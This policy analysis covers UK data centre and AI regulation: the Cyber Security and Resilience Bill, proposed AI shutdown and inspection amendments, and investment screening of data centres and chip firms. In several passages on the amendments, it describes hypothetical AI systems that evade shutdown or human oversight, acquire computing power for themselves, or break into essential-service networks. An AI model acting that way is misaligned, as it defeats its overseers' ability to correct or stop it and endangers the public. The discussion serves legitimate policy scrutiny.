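Cloud providers go on a different list, a register kept by the Information Commission, the successor to the data protection regulator. The Bill would add directors' names and the type of service to each entry. A company such as Microsoft could appear on both lists. Small providers are exempt. Computing that a company provides solely for its own business is also exempt, so a developer's private cluster is not a cloud service either.

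GCHQ would receive copies of both lists within four months of the relevant clauses taking effect, and then every year, and could use them for any of its functions. Ofcom could also disclose information to ministers, the police and other public authorities for national security or to prevent or investigate crime, provided the disclosure was relevant and proportionate.

Another clause, more useful for AI policy, allows Ofcom to pass information to the Secretary of State if it could help in assessing "the provision and availability of data centre services" in the UK, or in making policy on that subject or on national security. The proportionality requirement does not apply to these disclosures. A minister who wanted to know how much computing power the country had could therefore receive whatever Ofcom had collected and share it with officials working on AI. The AI Security Institute, the government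 body that tests advanced models, could probably receive it too. None of the sharing clauses gives the public a right to see the list.

Sharing information with other countries was more contentious. The Bill as introduced allowed disclosure to authorities in any country that had similar functions or roles in national security or criminal justice. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government promised in October 2026 to restrict this to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That would still allow the UK and Australia to compare their records of data centre operators.

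### The June votes and the powers over suppliers

MPs forced three votes when the Bill completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026, and the government won all of them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the results:

- New Clause 13, a digital sovereignty strategy to address foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255.
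- New Clause 14 lost by 151 to 258.
- Amendment 3, a ban on sharing information for certain foreign prosecutions where the accused might not get a fair trial, lost by 162 to 246.

New Clause 14 would have required the government to create a register of state actors that threatened the UK's cyber security, to guide ministers when they used their national security powers under the Bill. The register would not have listed data centres or recorded where computing power was located or how it was used.

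Another proposal came closer to addressing who controls the sites. New Clause 3, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have required a review of the risks from foreign state ownership of relevant bodies, including the number owned by foreign states. It was not one of the three proposals that MPs voted on.

The national security powers allow the Secretary of State to give directions to regulated companies when a threat to network and information systems endangers national security. According to DSIT's memorandum, any action must be necessary and proportionate. These powers are the main way the government can intervene under the Bill, and they go well beyond Ofcom's power to order security improvements. But they apply only to regulated companies, so they would not cover the developer with 9.9 MW unless the law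 regulated it in some other role, such as a cloud provider.

In August 2026 the government proposed to go further and act against high-risk suppliers. The measures could include a ban on buying from them, as Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported. Ministers already have a similar power over phone networks, which they used in 2022 to order operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G. (The Bill's separate provisions on "critical suppliers" do something else, since they put important suppliers under regulation rather than shutting them out.)

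The effect of a purchasing ban on data centres would depend on who owned the machines. It could stop a regulated operator from buying a particular company's power controls, cameras or servers. But a ban that applied only to the operator's purchases would not cover the servers and AI chips that colocation customers buy. Even a wider ban would restrict only the source of equipment and would not control how anyone used it.

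### When the duties would start

The Bill has taken more than a year to get this far. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page, MPs held the second reading debate on 6 January 2026 and finished the committee stage on 24 February. The Bill then carried over into a new parliamentary session, passed the Commons in June and reached the Lords on 17 June, where peers began detailed scrutiny in September.

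Shortly before the November votes, the Lords National Resilience Committee said the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needed. It urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Resources will matter because Ofcom would be taking on an industry that no regulator has supervised before.

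Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act. If the Lords accepted the Commons' position on 7 December, Royal Assent could follow quickly. If not, the Bill would go back to the Commons.

The data centre duties would start when ministers bring them into force through regulations, not at Royal Assent, and the factsheet gives no date. Ministers also have to define a significant incident, and they plan to consult the industry on the details. Operators would then have three months to notify Ofcom. The first list is therefore unlikely to exist before the second half of 2027 and could easily come later.

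## The attempt to add AI powers to the UK bill

The Cyber Bill had no clause on AI when ministers introduced it in November 2025. Over the following year, MPs and peers tried to use it to let ministers shut down data centres, to make AI models pass a test before release, and to have officials inspect developers. In October 2026 the government tabled an AI clause of its own.

Supporters of AI powers used a cyber security bill largely because the UK has no general AI statute to amend. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many existing laws may apply to AI systems, but no single body coordinates regulation and the law does not target the companies that create them. The Cyber Bill was already going through Parliament, and an amendment only had to be relevant to its subject. To meet that requirement, nearly every proposal had to present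 AI as a danger to the computer networks behind essential services.

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent MPs evidence on the Bill in January, citing the risks of autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. It had already helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety and a letter signed by more than 60 politicians.

### The shutdown clause in the Commons

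On 2 June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel named two types of national emergency that needed long-term planning: climate and nature, and AI and data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He had already proposed a new clause for the Bill in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026). The clause was meant to let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an AI emergency.

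Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell, a former Labour shadow chancellor.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June in a large group of amendments that also included proposals on foreign powers, elections and food retail. They voted on three proposals that day, but not on this clause, and it was not added to the Bill.

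### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, brought the idea back as an amendment for the Lords committee stage in September. Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, a Conservative and former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, backed it. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

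The text is in the list of amendments that UK Parliament published on 26 August. Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems.
2. An AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not a person was directing it.
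3. The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. A faulty AI tool about to stop card payments across the country might therefore qualify, even if no lives were in danger. The first condition is stricter because it requires actual harm to a system. The clause does not define "relevant" systems, but other amendments on the list use the phrase for systems belonging to companies regulated under the NIS Regulations.

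Clement-Jones also changed which AI systems could trigger the power. Under Sobel's wording, the AI system had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The Lords version also covered any AI system "operating from data centres", even if nobody outside the company could use it. An unreleased model that broke into a water company's network during testing would have been covered by the Lords version but probably not by the Commons one. The Lords version also placed duties on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, as well as on data centre operators. This mattered because a minister who can only shut down data centres in the UK cannot stop a model that runs in Virginia and serves British customers over the internet.

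Most of the clause dealt with preparation. Operators and AI providers would have had to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, set up secure communication channels with the Secretary of State and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another incident before restarting. Anyone who failed to meet these requirements could have gone to prison for up to two years. The exercises would have been most useful in colocation data centres, where it is hard to cut off only one tenant.

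However, the offence covered breaches of the preparation and restart rules, but not refusal of the shutdown order itself. The Secretary of State's power to close premises and turn off systems by force also depended on a suspected offence. In theory, a company that had installed the right equipment and attended every exercise could have refused to shut down without committing an offence or facing forced closure. Ministers might have closed this gap in the regulations they would have had to make before the clause could be used.

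Most of the safeguards would have applied after the powers were used. The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials had used force, the company could have asked the High Court to cancel or vary the requirements, or to award compensation. The notice and court provisions needed more work, because they still referred to the numbering from before the new subsection on prison terms was added.

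The Lords held the committee stage in Grand Committee, where there are no votes and a single objection can block an amendment, so the clause could not have passed there without the government's consent. Ministers were then resisting much milder penalties. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, rejected civil fines for senior executives, arguing that the Bill's corporate fines and later rules on board-level governance were enough.

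### Proposals to approve and inspect models

Other amendments on the August list would have applied before an emergency. Kidron proposed "red lines" for AI products that counted as digital services under the NIS Regulations. Before releasing such a product in the UK, a company would have had to show the AI Security Institute that the product could not, for example, evade shutdown, acquire a dangerous amount of computing power for itself, or substantially accelerate sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Clement-Jones and Harding supported this proposal too.

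The test is very demanding. A developer can show that a model refused to help with an attack in ten thousand trials, but that does not prove the model is incapable of helping. A model that can find software flaws for a defender can also usually find them for an attacker. If the Institute applied the wording literally, few of the strongest models would pass. It was also unclear whether the red lines would apply to AI models, and Kidron tabled a separate amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included them.

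On 26 August, Clement-Jones added a more practical proposal to the list. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. His amendment would have given it legal powers to set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers, and require remedies, including suspending a system's deployment. Ministers would have defined "frontier AI system" in regulations, and could have based the definition partly on the computing power used to train it. This was the closest any of these amendments came to governing AI through compute. But the Institute could have used these powers only when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities.

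### What the government proposed in October

On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering how the Bill could protect essential services against AI cyber risks and "loss of control" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The ideas under consideration included identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

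Harding had already tabled a clause in the Lords that would have required every regulated company to report near misses, events that could have compromised its data or services but did not, within 72 hours. In early September ministers had said the Bill's existing two-stage incident reports were sufficient, so the October statement was a shift towards her position.

The rest of the announcement did not depend on the Bill. Officials would plan how the government should respond to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The government would also extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two pilots found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses across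 18 departments. Narayan's statement did not propose a power to shut anything down.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its clause. According to Telecompaper, its official purpose was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations and industry consultation to follow. But Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused.

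The two accounts are compatible, because a narrow purpose can still require intrusive powers. An official investigating why an AI agent opened the wrong valves at a waterworks may need the developer's logs and access to the model, and may want the developer to rerun the failure. As Smith describes it, the clause is closer to Clement-Jones's plan for the AI Security Institute than to his shutdown power.

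The stated purpose would still limit how ministers could use the powers. If the powers exist to help officials understand AI cyber incidents, a minister who used them to examine a model unconnected to any incident or essential service would risk losing a court challenge.

The later regulations would set many of the important details, including how often officials could demand tests and the penalty for refusing. If the regulations applied the Bill's maximum fine of 4% of turnover to AI developers, a developer with £20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to £800 million. Parliament can usually approve or reject regulations but not amend them, so the Bill was the best opportunity for MPs and peers to change the details.

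### Reaching a developer through its customers

According to Smith, the legal route to regulating AI developers is the Bill's power to designate critical suppliers, which lets a regulator bring a supplier under the law. Ministers designed this power for cases like the Synnovis attack, in which trouble at a supplier disrupts an essential service.

As introduced, the Bill's supplier provisions apply only to a company that supplies goods or services directly to an organisation the regulator oversees, and that relies on network and information systems to do so. The regulator must also think that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Narayan told the Commons committee that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the provisions could bring in smaller companies,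 according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* reports that the Bill covers newly regulated companies whether or not they are established in the UK, so suppliers based abroad could also be included.

Suppose a British electricity network company uses an AI agent to decide how to reroute power when a line fails. The agent runs on a model that a Californian developer hosts on its own servers, and the network company pays the developer for access, which makes the developer a direct supplier. If the servers failed, or an attacker changed the agent's instructions, homes could lose power. The energy regulator could reasonably designate the developer as a critical supplier, and officials could then use the October powers to ask how the model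 had been tested.

Small changes in the commercial arrangement give different answers under the Bill's original wording:

| Arrangement | The developer's position | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The network company buys access from the developer | Direct supplier | Yes, if a failure could seriously disrupt supply |
| It buys software from a British firm, which pays the developer for the model | Supplier to the supplier | Probably not, though the regulator could designate the British firm |
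| It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers | Possibly no continuing supply | Doubtful |
| A data centre operator uses the developer's model to control its cooling | Direct supplier | Yes, by Ofcom, on the same test |
| The developer rents a hall in that data centre to train models | Customer | No, unless it also supplies something |

The second row is probably common, because many companies get AI as part of another firm's software. Peers tried to address this with amendment 15A, which would have extended designation beyond immediate contractual suppliers. Smith thinks the government's clause could also cover the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Inspection would probably not help much in that case. A developer in China with no British business may never have heard of the network company, and has little to lose by ignoring a letter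 from the UK authorities.

Lord Ravensdale wanted to narrow the power. His amendment would have stopped regulators from designating a supplier solely because one operator depended on it, and would have made them consider how many essential services used it and how easily they could switch. A leading AI developer might well meet the first test, since its model could be in use at banks, hospitals and power companies simultaneously. It might do less badly than a traditional supplier on the second if its customers could move to a rival's model in a few days. (An agent that has taken months to set up for one control room would be much harder to replace.)

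PauseAI UK pointed out in January that designation alone would not place any baseline duties on critical suppliers, and that later regulations would have to add them. Developers also face a practical problem, because several of the twelve sector regulators Ravensdale counted could take an interest in the same model.

### The objections

Smith complained first about the timing. The government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, a week before the Monday that Smith thought would be the only real chance to examine it. The clause would let the British state regulate the technology in this way for the first time, but it would not get the usual committee scrutiny.

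This objection is strong but slightly overstated. Anything the Lords add has to go back to the Commons, where MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Peers had also discussed AI shutdowns, inspections and near misses in September, and Narayan had announced the subject a week before the text appeared. But a debate on Lords amendments is no substitute for a committee that can take evidence and go through a clause line by line, and the Commons committee finished in February, eight months before the clause existed. Ministers have promised to consult operators and technical experts on the details, which will help, but the consultation will be about how to use a power that Parliament has already granted.

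The second complaint was that Britain would be regulating companies it depends on. The UK has no developer of its own at the frontier of general-purpose AI, as Smith notes, so its companies rely on American and Chinese models. Regulators already supervise foreign firms that do business in the UK, and a developer that sells to a British power company has chosen to enter that market. The harder problem is that a developer that disliked the terms could refuse to supply essential services, and power companies and hospitals would then lose access first.

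Smith's evidence on access comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Smith says it found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, which Smith blames on regulatory friction.

These figures do not show what the clause would do. Companies made those decisions before the clause existed and while the UK had no general AI statute, so other laws or commercial reasons must account for the 7%. The EU figure is a better guide to how many releases stricter regulation might delay or prevent. It differs from the UK figure by four releases in every hundred, and some of that difference may have nothing to do with AI law. Combining delayed and withheld models also treats a two-week wait the same as a permanent refusal, and the average is little help in judging whether the missing models were the most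 important.

A short delay can still do harm in cyber security. Smith gives the example of a flaw that OpenAI's tools had helped to find that same week in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Attackers with better models than the defenders would have an advantage, and the government's own pilots depend on frontier AI. Kidron's red lines would have been the most likely of the proposals to cause delay, because they required official approval before release. Officials can investigate an incident without holding up a launch, though a developer might worry about what that would lead to.

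Ministers answered the broader case against regulation by arguing that the public should not have to rely on developers' own assessments. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office announcement. His statement to MPs also showed that the voluntary alternative was uncertain. British officials had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's early access to new models. They succeeded, and by October the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a future US government or AI company chief executive might be less cooperative.

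Others thought the proposals did not go far enough. According to Kelly's headline, a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because British firms would still depend on foreign technology. A country that shuts down a dangerous model also needs an alternative to keep its services running.

### Incidents in services and training in data centres

The supplier power can cover a developer that supplies AI to an essential service. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips in a data centre is the operator's customer, buying space and electricity, so the operator's regulator cannot treat it as a supplier. A developer might therefore spend a year training a model in Slough without becoming a critical supplier to anyone.

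If the developer later sold that model to the electricity network company, officials could ask about it and might learn how much computing power its training had used. But they would be asking after training had finished, and only about a model that a British essential service had bought. The government would learn nothing about a model that the developer kept for internal use or sold only to advertisers.

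Clement-Jones's shutdown clause came nearer to covering training. It expressly required preparations at data centres used to train AI, and it seems to have used the NIS definition of a data centre without the size thresholds, so an AI developer's private 9.9 MW site might have been covered. But a minister could not have ordered a shutdown until an AI system had helped to compromise a network. The power might have been available within hours if a model in training broke into a hospital's systems. A minister would have had no grounds for an order, however, if a developer found after training that its model could design a biological weapon but the model had not helped to compromise a network.

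The October measure most relevant to training was outside the Bill. Narayan told MPs that reducing AI risk might increasingly depend on independent checks of what companies claim about how they develop and run their systems, and that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help. Hardware that reported what a cluster of chips was doing would give officials evidence they cannot get from a data centre's power supply or tenant list. For now, the government only plans to explore the technology, and no company has to install it.

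## UK screening of investment in data centres, chips and AI firms

The NSI Act, in force since January 2022, already gave ministers a strong power over takeovers while MPs and peers were debating new powers. The Act does not define "national security", so a minister could in principle use it to address the risk from a dangerous AI model, as well as espionage or sabotage. But it applies only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset.

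### From notification to final order

The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office handles the cases. Louise Haigh, who became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster in July 2026, now makes the decisions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

A buyer must notify the unit before completing a deal if the target company carries on an activity listed in regulations and the buyer's stake crosses a threshold. The regulations cover 17 sensitive sectors, including data infrastructure, AI and computing hardware. The thresholds are more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of the shares or votes. Gaining enough votes to pass or block company resolutions also counts. An investor that goes from 20% to 30% must notify. It can then go to 45% without notifying again, but must notify before going to 55%. The duty applies to both British and foreign buyers, whereas Japan's Foreign Exchange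 and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) screens foreign investors.

For other deals, notification is voluntary. Ministers can "call in" a deal for detailed review up to five years after completion, as long as they act within six months of learning about it, so a buyer worried about a later review may prefer to notify them and get an answer. They can also call in a stake below 25% if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. The UK Government's running list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), includes an order on Bharti Televentures' purchase of 24.5% of BT.

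The call-in power also covers assets, including land (Magee, *UK Government responds to NSIA Consultation*), equipment, and ideas and techniques of economic value. The Cabinet Office's November 2026 decision, *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited and Hytera Communications*, concerns rights to know-how for digital mobile radio, and no company was acquired. Someone who buys only assets is never required to notify the government.

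A notified deal goes through these stages:

1. The unit accepts or rejects the form. For mandatory notifications this took 11 working days on average in 2025-26, up from 7 the year before.
2. Ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in.
3. After a call-in they have another 30 working days, which they can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees.
4. They either clear the deal or make a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it.

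The review period pauses while the parties answer formal requests for information. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives a median of 122 working days, or nearly six months, from receiving a notification to making a final order.

Completing a notifiable deal without approval is a criminal offence, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The maximum prison sentence is five years, and the maximum fine is £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government found 42 potential offences in 2025-26 but fined nobody, and White & Case report that it has never imposed a penalty for failing to notify. A notifiable deal completed without approval is also legally void, which may worry investors more. For example, a bank that lends against shares in a data centre operator will want to know that the borrower owns them. Buyers who failed to notify can apply for retrospective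 approval, and 42 did so in 2025-26.

### Which data centre deals are notifiable

The current rules on data centres never use the term "data centre". Under *Schedule 9 Data infrastructure*, physical or virtual infrastructure counts in any of these situations:

- It stores, processes or transmits data used in running a listed public body, and the target company has a contract with that body to do so. A subcontractor counts too, if someone has notified it that it is part of the chain.
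- Communications companies use it to exchange traffic with one another, and no such company owns it.
- It links a public network to one that includes a submarine cable.

The list of public bodies has more than 100 entries, from GCHQ and the Bank of England to the driver licensing agency. Local councils and individual NHS trusts are not on it. If the infrastructure is covered, so are companies that own it, manage the building, have physical access to repair the equipment, or hold administrator rights over it.

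This test depends mainly on who the operator's customers are. An operator with a single rack of servers under contract to the driver licensing agency is in scope, while one with 100 MW of AI chips and only private customers is out of scope unless networks also exchange traffic at its site. Many large colocation data centres host such exchanges because customers like to be near them, so the schedule probably covers more of the industry than its public-sector wording suggests. But a remote site built for training AI models has little need to host one.

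The government consulted on new schedules in July 2025 and published its decisions on 12 March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The new data infrastructure schedule would cover "all third-party operated data centres" and certain cloud providers and managed service providers. The public-sector test would move to the schedule for critical suppliers to government.

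Law firms disagree about whether the sector reforms clarify the rules or expand them. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) calls the reforms clarificatory, and the government's announcement, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, lists data infrastructure among the "clarifying amendments". Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) says that mandatory notification would expand for data centres, and Orrick's *UK Government Launches Consultation on Proposed Reforms to the NSIA Regime* (2025) also described the scope as broader.

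Goodwin and Orrick are right about data centres. The current schedule does not cover a colocation operator with no public-sector work and no network exchange, but the new one would, however small the operator. A footnote in the consultation response probably explains the confusion. It defines "changes" as changes to the July 2025 proposals, not to the current law. The government made only one technical amendment to those proposals, to the definition of a data centre, and they already included the extension.

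However, the response does not specify which cloud providers the extension covers. The term "third-party operated" excludes enterprise data centres, so an AI developer that runs its own training site would not come under this schedule. The reform would also narrow the public-sector test, so some suppliers to smaller public bodies may no longer be covered. The July 2025 draft limited the test to 24 ministerial departments and to specific services, according to Burges Salmon's *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms*, but the government has since promised to list which other bodies are in scope.

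Several respondents wanted a threshold to exclude less important data centres. The government refused because a small site can be critical to a mission, and because one group could buy many small sites that were each below the threshold. The Cyber Bill's 1 MW threshold has this weakness. A buyer of ten 0.9 MW colocation sites would have to get clearance under the new NSI schedule, but the operator would have no automatic duties under the Cyber Bill.

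### AI developers and chip companies

The reform also redraws the sectors closest to AI development:

| Sector | Covered now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Companies that research AI, or develop or produce products that use it, for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security | Companies that create or modify AI systems, and some testing relevant to national security |
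| Computing hardware | Processor design and the intellectual property behind it, among other activities | Merged into a new semiconductor schedule |
| Semiconductors | Part of the advanced materials schedule | A separate schedule, which adds advanced packaging and more of the design process for processors and memory chips |

The current AI schedule covers companies that make facial recognition software more clearly than those that make general-purpose models. A general-purpose developer could argue that it pursues none of the three listed purposes, but this is hard to defend when its model can identify objects in photographs and find security flaws in software. Under the July 2025 proposals, the schedule would cover creating or improving the capabilities of AI, which would clearly include general-purpose developers.

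The government also wants fewer notifications from companies that merely use AI. It originally proposed to exclude "off-the-shelf" AI used in internal processes. After the consultation, it promised to also exclude licensed third-party systems, routine business use, and certain modifications and tests. It is still working on the precise definition. Some respondents recommended a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of revisions doesn't include one. A threshold would have been simple to check, but it would have missed capable models trained with relatively little computing power.

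Even with a perfect definition, whether investors had to notify the government would depend on how a developer raised its money. If five investors each took 15% of an AI company, they would together own three-quarters of it, but none would have to notify unless its votes let it block shareholder resolutions. Ministers could still call in for review any of the five stakes that gave the investor material influence.

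The semiconductor schedule will stay broad. Respondents asked the government to leave out mature technology, but it replied that a narrower scope would create significant gaps. The addition of advanced packaging matters for AI because makers of AI chips use it to join processors and high-speed memory in one unit. The schedule covers companies that design, make or enable the production of chips, so buying 5,000 finished Nvidia chips would not by itself bring a company into the sector.

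These changes were not law at the last published update. The government planned to lay the regulations before Parliament during 2026, but in July it still only intended to. On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. There is no sign that the government has laid the regulations since. Both Houses had to approve the original regulations in draft, according to *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), and the new ones will presumably need the same approval. The 2021 schedules apply until the new regulations take effect.

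### What ministers have done with the power

In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, 16% more than the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 and called in 54 of them. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, down from 17. Eight of the nine imposed conditions and one blocked the deal.

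Data infrastructure accounted for three of the nine orders, more than any sector except advanced materials, which had five (a deal can count towards several sectors). Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) adds that data infrastructure featured in 27% of the 44 deals cleared after a call-in, or about twelve. So about one in five called-in data infrastructure deals that reached a decision ended in an order, compared with about one in six across all sectors. A called-in data infrastructure deal therefore does not look much more likely to end in an order than other called-in deals, and three orders are too few to read much into the difference.

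Clifford Chance's list of sectors linked to the year's final orders does not include AI or computing hardware. Synthetic biology was the only sector with no call-ins, so AI and computing hardware each had at least one.

No published final order names a data centre operator or cloud provider as the target. The data infrastructure orders may concern companies such as RETN, a network operator on the government's list, since the schedule also covers places where networks connect. Manx Telecom, also on the list, runs data centres on the Isle of Man, but its main business is telephony and broadband. The government does not have to publish anything about a deal before it makes a final order, so it may have examined and cleared several data centre purchases without the public knowing.

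Chip companies, by contrast, have been among the Act's most prominent cases:

- In November 2022 ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales.
- The following month they blocked a Shanghai company from buying HiLight Research, which designed chips for optical communications.
- In 2024 they ordered FTDI Holding to sell its 80.2% stake in the Scottish chip designer FTDI. A sale of that stake to another buyer led to a further order, published in July 2026 in Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026).
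- In August 2026 they published a decision on patents and know-how for making advanced chips with beams of atoms, which a company was acquiring from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026)).

The only deal ministers blocked in 2025-26 was a joint venture that would have given a Chinese company dual-use technology for graphene, an ultra-thin form of carbon. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published* (2026), the concern was about know-how and intellectual property.

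Orders that impose conditions are more common. White & Case list requirements on information, physical and personnel security, governance, data protection, and notifying the government before certain actions. Katten (2026) adds limits on transferring intellectual property or data. In 2025 the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacturing and supplying from the UK, according to RUSI. All these conditions could work for a data centre.

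### Three deals that would put AI chips in foreign hands

If a Canadian pension fund buys 60% of a colocation operator in Slough, the Act applies because the fund gains control of a company. For now, the fund must notify only if the operator has a relevant public-sector contract, hosts a network exchange or falls within another sensitive sector. Otherwise notification is voluntary, though ministers can still call in the deal. Under the new schedule, the fund would have to notify in every case.

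If the fund buys only the land and building, and the operator stays on as a tenant, the deal is an asset purchase, so the fund would have no duty to notify even after the reform. Ministers could call the deal in, but they would have to hear about it first.

If an American AI developer buys a field and builds a 100 MW data centre on it to train its own models, the purchase counts as an acquisition because it gives the developer the right to use the land, but the construction does not. Ministers could therefore call in the purchase if they reasonably suspected a risk to national security. The government's published policy treats land as a concern mainly when it is a sensitive site or close to one, but officials may also consider its intended use.

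The energy industry provides precedents. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of the Stonehill project asset development rights by Stonehill Energy Storage* (2022) records a final order on the rights to develop a battery project. Another order on the government's list concerns a company that gained control of an 80 MW battery site through an electricity generation licence. Ministers can therefore act on infrastructure projects without waiting for someone to buy an established operator.

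But they would have to act early, because the six months start when they become aware of the land purchase, and a large data centre takes much longer than that to build. If the developer already owned the land, there would be no land deal to review. Chips are equipment, so buying them could in theory count as an asset deal, but using the Act against an ordinary order for servers would be a stretch. The planned data infrastructure schedule would not help, because the developer would be running the site for itself.

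A developer may instead buy the shares of a small company that holds the site, the planning permission and the grid connection. A company with no working data centre would probably not be in the data infrastructure sector, so the buyer would still have no duty to notify, but ministers could call in the deal.

A foreign AI developer that rents a year of computing time from a British cloud provider buys no shares, so it has nothing to notify. It is less clear whether ministers could call in the deal. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right "in, or in relation to" it that allows them to use it, and a contract for exclusive use of 5,000 identified chips arguably fits that description. The person doesn't have to own the asset. In 2022, for example, ministers blocked a licence that would have let a Beijing company use vision-sensing technology from the University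 of Manchester.

The case for treating an ordinary cloud account as an acquisition is much weaker. The provider chooses which machines run the customer's work and can move it between them, so the customer receives a service and may never control any particular chip. No published order has treated rented computing time as an acquisition. Ministers who tried to do so would face a serious legal argument, which a court might not settle before the year was over.

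### Harmless deals and the cost of finding the others

The main complaint against the regime is that it examines many deals but restricts very few. Clifford Chance calculate that 0.4% of notified acquisitions led to a final order. Paul, Weiss put the wait for a straightforward deal at about two months, roughly three weeks longer than when the regime began. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes existing concerns that the regime is too broad and that the volume of notifications is delaying the start of reviews.

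The government points out that it cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without a call-in, and decided every one within the 30 working days allowed. But the 30 days begin only when the unit accepts the form, and acceptance has been taking longer. Ministers have acknowledged the problem. They also plan to exempt internal reorganisations, in which a company moves a subsidiary from one part of its group to another without changing the ultimate owner.

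Some buyers never attempt a deal they expect ministers to block, and four withdrew after a call-in in 2025-26, so a low rate of orders doesn't by itself show that screening is wasteful. But the figures suggest that the mandatory rules are poorly targeted. According to Dechert, ministers called in about 10% of voluntary notifications and only 4% of mandatory ones. Only five of the nine orders came from notified acquisitions. Two followed applications for retrospective approval, and the other two presumably concerned deals that ministers found for themselves. Dechert also criticises the annual report for not explaining what security concerns led to particular call-ins.

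The complaint is weaker for data centres because there are fewer companies to buy. If a quarter of the UK's 68 colocation operators changed hands in one year, the new schedule would produce at most 17 extra notifications, about 1% of the current total. Smaller sites, cloud providers and companies that service the equipment would add more, and some respondents thought the government had underestimated the increase. The government kept its estimate but admitted that the data made accurate prediction difficult. Even so, a two-month wait is a minor delay for a buyer who expects to own a data centre for twenty years.

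### The four questions at the moment of sale

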